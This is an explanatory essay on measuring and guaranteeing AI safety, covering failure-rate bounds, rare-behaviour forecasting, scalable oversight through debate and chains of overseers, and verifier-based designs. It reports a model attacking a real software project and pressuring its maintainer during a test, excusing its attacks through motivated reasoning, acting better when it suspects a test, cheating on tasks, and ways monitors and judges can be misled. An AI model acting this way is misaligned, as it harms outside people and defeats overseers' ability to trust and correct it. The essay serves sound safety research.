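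For a typical case with 20 training tokens per weight and three bits per weight, C is about 1/9. With 50,000 possible tokens, the four added terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which total 1.8. If the training loss is 2, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. In training, the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14%. The bound guarantees an average of at least about 2% if each next token is drawn afresh while the training text before it stays the same. Random guessing would give 0.002%.

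Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound, allowing a 1% chance that it fails, on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The bound tightened as the models grew. Their fitted curve for Σ falls from about 0.67 at 100 million weights to 0.32 at 5 billion, and the rounding gap also shrank. But the two largest terms did not change, because they depend on C, which stays constant when data and weights grow in proportion.

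They then replaced the count of weights with an estimate of how much information the model had absorbed from its data, which grows more slowly than the data itself. This gave worse bounds at the sizes they tested, but the gap between expected and training loss eventually shrinks in proportion to D^(−0.185), where D is the number of training tokens. At that rate, cutting the gap to a tenth of its size takes about 250,000 times as much data. They suspect that a better treatment of the random-guessing term would double the exponent, which would reduce the factor to about 500.

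This is an exception to Yao's picture of guarantees that get harder as systems grow. But the guarantee covers only average prediction quality, and an average can hide a rare disaster. If the loss rose from 2 to 20 in one context in a million, the average would rise by 0.000018, a hundred-thousandth of the 1.8 in the example. Finzi and colleagues also point out that their bound applies to single tokens in contexts from the training text, and that the quality of what a model writes may matter more. The bound doesn't cover the effects of later reinforcement learning.

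### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

A test that only counts failures misses some of the risk. Language model outputs are partly random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer may have had a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each prompt in a small test, then used the highest values to predict how high it would get in a much larger set of prompts.

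Let q(n) be the chance of a harmful output that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that for large n

−ln q(n) = K / nᶜ

where K and c are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect this form for many distributions. To take an invented case, suppose q is 1 in 22,000 at n = 100 and 1 in 3,000 at n = 1,000. Then −ln q has fallen from 10 to 8, and it falls by another fifth with every tenfold increase in n. The forecast is about 1 in 600 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of a million.

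The chance of at least one failure over a whole deployment combines the risks of all its prompts:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000, this is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

The main experiments covered requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. For most of them, the researchers tracked the probability of one specified harmful output, which is easier to measure than harmful answers in general. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. By the rule of three, 900 trials without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 300.

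Across all test sizes, though, the new method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, without concentrating on the riskiest, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, would affect the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one.

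A forecast that is too low a third of the time isn't a guarantee, because it has no stated limit on its error. It could still help a developer decide what to examine before release. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and nobody has checked the fitted curve against the billions of prompts that a popular service receives.

### New uses and hostile users

Counting, generalisation bounds and forecasts all assume that future situations come from the same distribution as the test. Small departures can ruin the numbers. If a fraction ε of future use is of a kind that the test left out, the test gives no information about that fraction, and the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

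(1 − ε) × 3/n + ε

With three million clean trials and 1% new use, the bound rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred. Developers can draw their test prompts from past use or a small early release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but this doesn't help when use changes over time. The problem especially affects more capable models because people try them on jobs they wouldn't have given to earlier models.

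Hostile users cause a worse kind of shift. If a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who simply repeats it 30,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. When users adapt their prompts to the model's replies, the prompts no longer come from the test distribution. Unlike certified robustness, which holds for every input in its range, a sampled failure rate gives no guarantee about inputs that an attacker searches for.

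Howe and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models are not consistently harder to attack unless developers also train them against hostile inputs. Even against models with that training, attackers' success rose smoothly with the computing power they used. Extra thinking time may help more than size. Jones and colleagues cite two studies in which a model that used more computation on each answer could become more resistant to attempts to get around its safety training. If so, a guarantee has to specify the thinking time along with the weights, because a setting with less of it might not have the same failure rate.

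Newer models are not better on every measure either. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. But it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

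### The July 2026 incidents and the replay

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

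Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The rate depends heavily on which runs we count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found those four and nothing similar or worse, which is one in 120 million. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, all from cyber tests in which the model might have reached the internet, found three of the four, or one in 47,000. AISI and Anthropic used different test conditions and definitions of an incident, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But a developer who quoted the lowest rate would mostly be counting situations in which the model had little opportunity to do harm.

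AISI then studied whether the behaviour would recur. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious case with simulated responses and no internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the history of the work with a summary. The researchers added to this summary evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

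After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would therefore have done much better on a test that asked it questions than on one that gave it tasks.

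The institute also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason found in its written reasoning for the times it stopped short.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
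| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros are not equally reliable. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so its rate might rise wherever an attack is easier. The rate rose across OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may be part of the reason. A zero is also a weak bound, because even 300 clean, independent runs would only put the rate below 1%, and repeated runs of the same 100 scenarios are not fully independent.

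Mythos 5 also tended to make excuses for its attacks. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated when the evidence didn't support this. For example, it cited a project file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A monitor that accepts the excuse records no failure for that trial, so the bound calculated from its records is too low.

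### Models that recognise tests

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected a test.

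Suspicion can also bias a test in the other direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network. The institute still recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence when the model thought it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had stated the same thing while attacking a real person.

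The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the remaining trials reveal how it acts when it takes a situation to be real, and n clean trials put that failure rate below

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, testers need ten times as many trials as they would if it recognised none. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials is enough. Testers rarely know what fraction the model recognises, because it may recognise a test without writing that down.

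Models are recognising tests more often. Anthropic has examined its models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test affected a choice they made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

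One way to find out is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, that added a line to a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, the version of the same model for general use, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 reacts the same way when it suspects a test without being told, a test that it recognised would understate its cheating about fivefold. The comparison covers only one rather obvious task, but developers could run the same check on every test whose results they rely on.

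### What system cards claim

Developers report their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

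The summaries of both cards give the rating as a word with no probability, whereas the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is a number. A reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, so it is hard to name a test result that would refute the rating. The percentages that Anthropic reports elsewhere, such as the share of transcripts with signs of test awareness, are rates measured in particular tests, not upper limits on failure in use.

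The ratings rest on a longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic argues there that severe misalignment which broadly affects a model's behaviour, and which it hasn't detected, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the current models' training processes, and the alignment tests. Each of these claims is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

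Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four arguments alone cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of four. Together they would cut the odds by a factor of 256 if they were independent, but still only four if one mistake undermined them all. One possible shared mistake, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would weaken both the alignment tests and any reassurance from earlier models that rested on similar tests.

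## Supervising a stronger system with a weaker one

A test result is reliable only if the judge counts the failures accurately. Training depends even more on the judge, because gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever the judge rewards. An overseer is a person or AI system that judges another system's work. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. Readers who don't understand the subject can't tell whether the report is right, so they can't give feedback that would improve the next one. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep such feedback accurate as systems become more capable than their overseers, usually by having AI systems help judge the work.

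### Why the training signal weakens

Suppose a system writes 1,000 reports of varying quality, and training favours the one with the highest score. A perfect judge would pick a report about 3.2 standard deviations better than the average. If each score is instead the report's true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does, the winner is on average only 2.3 standard deviations better. If the errors vary three times as much as the quality, this falls to 1.0.

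Supervision errors that a system can cause are worse than random ones, because training teaches the system to cause them, while random errors only weaken the training signal. If a confident tone raises the score, reports will become more confident whether or not they become more accurate. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent one of the main methods of scalable oversight and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, gave an example from Go in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns moves that work against weak players. Its score keeps rising while its play gets worse, and it then loses badly to a strong player.

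The problem doesn't arise where checking work is much easier than doing it, as with a formal proof, or while people can still follow the work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts, though the longest ones required some help from other models. He argues that this gives developers a ground truth, so they can see that a model did something wrong, change the training and check again. They would lose this ability with a system smarter than its overseers, because its mistakes could be too subtle for anyone to catch.

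### How a debate can help a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning, which gives it an incentive to expose the other's errors.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater defends the code by tracing the calculation. The second then disputes one step, a call to an existing library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version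 number, without having to understand the rest of the change.

The 2018 paper made this advantage precise with complexity theory. A judge working alone in polynomial time can settle only questions that have a fast method. One adviser who supplies evidence extends this to NP. Two debaters who play perfectly extend it to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

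A board game illustrates why. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts 40 moves, with ten options at each. The game can go in 10⁴⁰ ways, far too many to examine. But the debater who answers "yes" can play the first player's moves while the opponent plays the second player's, and the judge only has to see who wins. The "yes" debater can win whatever the opponent does if a forced win exists, and the "no" debater can always prevent a win if it doesn't, so the judge gets the right answer from a single game. A computer can quickly translate any question in PSPACE into a game of this kind, with a number of moves polynomial in the size of the question.

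The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and perfect play may require searching all 10⁴⁰ games. Real debaters will be much stronger than the judge but still limited, and their limits turned out to matter in practice.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI with human debaters. They argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problems. According to Irving, her team fixed several weaknesses in the rules but then found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained an error if neither debater knew where the error was. The honest debater could only say that something must be wrong, which rarely persuades a judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

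Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has a factor, but no known method finds the factor efficiently on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has to pick a range to dispute, and the dishonest one divides that range into ten again. To expose the lie, the honest debater would have to pick the range containing the factor about 300 times in a row, which amounts to finding the factor. If it picks a range without a factor even once, the dishonest debater wins because all its remaining claims are true.

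Irving argues that the problem can affect any method in which a system explains its own work, not just debate, because the system may be good at finding evidence for a claim and bad at finding evidence against it. One remedy, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debater to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check every part. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but for the program above this would mean documenting why every piece of code works. Debate would lose its main advantage, that most of the argument never has to be written down or read.

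### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes what the honest side has to do. It no longer has to find the flaw, but only to be suitably unsure about where it is. One system, the prover, makes a claim, and the other, the estimator, says how likely the claim is to be true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would together establish it.
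2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The next round examines that subclaim in the same way. In the last round, a human judges a claim simple enough to check directly.

When a round examines a claim more closely, the prover receives

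reward = weight × direction × (outcome − p)

where p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and the outcome is 1 or 0 according to whether the claim holds on closer examination. The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator receives the opposite amount. The weights grow from round to round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

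Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and, since each is equally likely to be the false one, gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover challenges one of these estimates as too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator also correctly rejects the overall claim, because one false subclaim is enough to invalidate it. The estimator therefore wins even though nobody can find the flaw, whereas in the older protocol the liar would have won.

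Honest provers are at a disadvantage when their arguments are delicate, because an estimator that assigns a little doubt to every subclaim can cast serious doubt on a true conclusion that needs all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. If instead a claim that a drug works rests on a majority of studies, and two thirds of them are favourable, overturning that majority means discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4. A claim that depends on broad evidence is therefore more stable than one that depends on a long chain of deductions.

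Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the prover answers the original question correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if its arguments are stable and it knows the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend. Here ε is an error level the designers choose, and equilibrium means neither system could do noticeably better by changing its strategy. If the arguments aren't stable, the protocol is conservative and rejects some true claims. The July 2026 version of the paper notes that an earlier preprint contained an error in the main theorem, which three of the researchers found and fixed.

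The computation that the proof allows the estimator grows with

8^q × (ρ^(d+1) / ε)²

where q is the number of subclaims per round and d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 2, d = 5 and ε = 1%, the squared term is about 41 million. With ρ = 4 it is about 170 billion. These are upper bounds, and a real estimator may need much less. But an error ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100, while a tenfold stricter limit needs only ten times as many trials in a simple test. The conditions also tighten. With ρ = 4 and the other values unchanged, they must hold for all but about one question in 410,000.

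Measured against the five parts of a guarantee, the result has a precise property and a stated probability of failure. Its range is an average over a distribution of questions, so it can fail if that distribution shifts. The theorem covers the strategies that the game rewards, but it does not show that gradient descent finds them or that the prover still follows them when nobody is running a debate. Irving, one of the protocol's designers, told 80,000 Hours that the field still has no good solution to obfuscated arguments and that none of the oversight methods in use definitely works at scale. He also said that current models manage only a few turns of debate before their accuracy decays, so experiments on them provide little evidence about the long exchanges that the theory describes.

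### Students that outperform their teachers

Another line of work asked whether a strong system could learn the right lesson from a poor teacher. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older. If GPT-4 had simply imitated its teacher, it would have copied the mistakes. Instead it did consistently better than the teacher, an effect that the team named weak-to-strong generalisation. They measured it by the share of the gap that the student closed:

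(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60, the student scores 72, and the same student would score 80 after training on correct answers, the student has closed 60% of the gap. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when an extra term in the loss reinforced its own confident answers, even where they differed from the teacher's. The results were weaker on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what developers need for alignment.

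The experiment was an imperfect analogy for people supervising superhuman systems. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of writing by people who could do these tasks better than its teacher, so the weak labels may only have had to draw out knowledge it already had. No such text exists for work that no human can do. The teacher's mistakes were also those of a small model, and a strong model may learn to reproduce the systematic mistakes of human judges more easily.

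Later researchers extended the method to image models and worked out mathematical conditions under which a student corrects its teacher's errors. The practical emphasis has since shifted to using models to judge other models. Irving thinks, but is not certain, that developers have models critique answers to tasks that can't be checked automatically, and he expects this to break down eventually. He describes the leading companies' plans as a mixture of training a model to have a good character, having models help supervise their successors, and monitoring them closely.

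### Measuring oversight with games

If each generation of models is to supervise the next, it matters how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat the oversight. They rated both on the Elo scale, which chess players use. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

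P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

In each game, a model has one rating for its skill as an overseer and another for its skill as an opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, which they approximated with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill to stay flat until a model was able enough to play at all, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off when further ability no longer helped.

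A simple counting game showed all three stages. Two players take turns raising a total by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. Models wrote programs to play the game, and once a model could discover this strategy, a more capable one could do no better.

For the four oversight games, which were more complicated, the table shows how skill changed with general ability and how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher. The success rates are for the best number of intermediate overseers.

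| Game | Overseer's task | As general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a flaw that another model hid in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
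| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI contained in a story told by a third model | Overseers improve, opponents stay nearly level | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other results but only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger debaters didn't mislead judges more often in the main test, while stronger judges did better. On one of the other question sets, though, neither side improved much with ability.

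In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better mostly because they were better programmers. They more often produced a flawed program that still passed its tests, but those programs were no more likely to get past the overseer. Even the strongest opponents did not win much more than half their games against the weakest overseers. The 10% success rate thus seems to be a forecast, made by extending the fitted lines beyond the matches that Engels and colleagues observed. It assumes that neither side's skill levels off.

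### A chain of overseers

One way to supervise a much stronger system is to work up to it in steps. A trusted model oversees one slightly more capable than itself. If that succeeds, people trust the new model and have it oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

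Suppose that one point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and let *a* be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning its lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. If the total gap in general ability is *g* and the chain has *n* equal steps, each opponent is g/n points more capable than its overseer. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))ⁿ

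With no advantage and a 400-point gap, a single step succeeds with probability 1/11, or about 9%. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed about 6% of the time. However small the steps are, each has less than a 50% chance of success, so adding steps lowers the overall chance. The result is very different with an advantage of 800 points and a gap of 1,000.

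| Steps | No advantage, 400-point gap | 800-point advantage, 1,000-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 72.1% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 85.7% |
| 12 | less than 0.01% | 82.5% |

A single overseer in the right-hand column is 200 points behind in the game, but in a chain of six steps, each overseer is 633 points ahead. Beyond six steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier steps. A chain can therefore only multiply an advantage that overseers already have. Designers would do better to look for tasks that favour the overseer than to add more overseers.

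The best chain in the table fails 14% of the time. If developers had to repeat it for each new family of models, and one failure meant a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would drop below half after five repetitions. Cutting the failure rate to 1% would require an advantage of about 1,280 points instead of 800, and each further tenfold cut would require about 400 more. Reaching one failure in a billion, the figure aviation regulators use, would require about 4,080 points. Nobody could confirm such a figure by playing games. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pair of models in Wargames, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 50% but far too few to measure a rate of one in a million.

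The scores are limited evidence for other reasons too. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that each step succeeds or fails independently. A mistake that one overseer passes on to its successor would break that assumption. They also instructed models to play the opponent, and a model that developed an opponent's aims during training may behave differently. The debate setup also relies on the debaters opposing each other, whereas capable systems might cooperate against the judge.

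An overseer that finds the hostile player in Mafia has caught one deception, but it hasn't turned the other model into a reliable overseer for the next step. The calculation assumes that the first achieves the second. In a real chain, developers would need a way to correct a model after catching it, and some reason to think that the correction had worked.

### Four assessments of the prospects

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will succeed in time. He debated Irving in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. *Transcript*, by the forum writer gustaf (2026), records him as expecting that aligning superintelligence will be "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes his general case that AI won't stop at human ability,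 that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if developers build such a system with anything like present methods.

Irving's disagreement is narrower than it may sound. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that superintelligence would most likely arrive in two to three years, that the time to slow down is now, and that he saw no prospect of specifying such a system's goals exactly. He thinks people will fail if alignment requires hitting a precise target, but he hopes the target is broad. A model that starts close enough to good behaviour might then correct small errors while helping to supervise its own training, and so move closer still, whereas one that starts too far away would drift further off. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether errors shrink or grow when a system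 helps to train its successor. Current models provide little evidence on this, because people can still check most of what these models do.

Irving also defends the idea behind debate with an example from American politics. As Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote, and he would wait until enough opponents had left the chamber. A rival with the same skill and attention would have pointed this out, and the Senate could have changed the rule. On this view, people don't need to match a very capable system as long as an equally capable one has a reason to expose it. The example supports debate only if such a rival exists and doesn't prefer to make a deal.

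Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and heads the Alignment Research Center, sounded more worried in an interview in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing the intended task, should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

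The fact that each approach is unlikely to work doesn't mean that at least one of them is unlikely to work, although people would have to know which one had worked. Combining several approaches helps little if one mistake could undermine them all, as with the arguments in Anthropic's risk report. Debate, chains of overseers and AI-led alignment research share such a weakness, because they all need someone to judge results that people can't fully check.

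Hubinger is more optimistic about current language models. He considers most of them "pretty well aligned" and expects developers to deal with misbehaviour that they can easily detect. He wrote this before July 2026, when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, but the incident fits his distinction between misbehaviour that is easy to detect and misbehaviour that is hard to detect, since investigators could read what the model had done. He worries that success on easy cases is weak evidence of success on hard ones. Most misaligned models found so far revealed their misalignment, often by writing down their reasons, and more capable models may hide theirs better.

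Two years earlier, the route to catastrophe that most concerned Hubinger was training on long tasks in the real world, such as managing a company, and he gave it a 20–25% chance. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so training would reward seeking them. A system that came to pursue its own long-term goals would then have a reason to behave well during training to protect those goals from change. Once it behaved well for this reason, rewarding good results would no longer correct its goals. In 2025, Hubinger thought developers had barely begun this kind of training, so its apparent harmlessness was not yet evidence that it was safe.

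He recommends examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. A more capable model can act better in a test, but it isn't obvious that it can do so without thinking about the test. Examining internal activity could become less useful if developers trained models directly on what the instruments show, because that would also reward thoughts that the instruments misread.

Hubinger also expects that developers will eventually have to train some models without being able to tell afterwards whether the training worked. Their best evidence would come from testing their methods on models into which they had deliberately built a known flaw. Because the researchers know what they hid, they can check whether a method catches it, but they would lack this ground truth in real oversight. How well the results apply to a new system depends on how closely the flaws that arise in training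 resemble the ones that people thought to build.

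## Guarantees from a separate verifier and a model of the world

Oversight fails when nobody can judge an AI system's finished work. Some researchers would instead require a proof with each proposal, so that people only need a reliable way to check proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. An untrusted network proposes an action or a program, and a separate verifier accepts the proposal only with a certificate that it meets a safety specification. The certificate is relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.

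### A gate between the network and the world

Suppose a network controls the outlet valve of a water tank that overflows when the level reaches 100 centimetres. The level is now 90, and the specification is that it must stay below 100. According to the world model, the level rises by 0 to 3 centimetres a minute while the valve is shut. If the network proposes to keep the valve shut for three minutes, the level can reach at most 99, so the verifier accepts the plan. If it proposes four minutes, the level could reach 102, so the verifier rejects the plan, even though the tank might well not have overflowed.

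The verifier does not examine the network, so its verdict is equally sound whether training produced a network that works well, one that makes errors or one that is optimizing to flood the building. This avoids having to prove anything about billions of weights. The verifier will refuse some harmless proposals, a limitation that program checkers already accept to get around Rice's theorem. In terms of the five parts of a guarantee, the world model fixes the range of situations, the specification fixes the property, and the guaranteed system is the network together with its gate. The network must be able to reach the valve only through the gate, because the guarantee does not cover any other route.

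Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
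| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules assembled by AI from parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
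| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

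The levels are not comparable across columns. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to that simulator. Level 5 for world models suits pure software, because a program that sorts lists correctly does so in every possible world.

People are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case, which is how the tank's model treats the inflow. This can make the verifier reject too many actions to be useful. For example, if the model lets a pedestrian move anywhere at any moment, it is impossible to prove that a car can safely drive past one.

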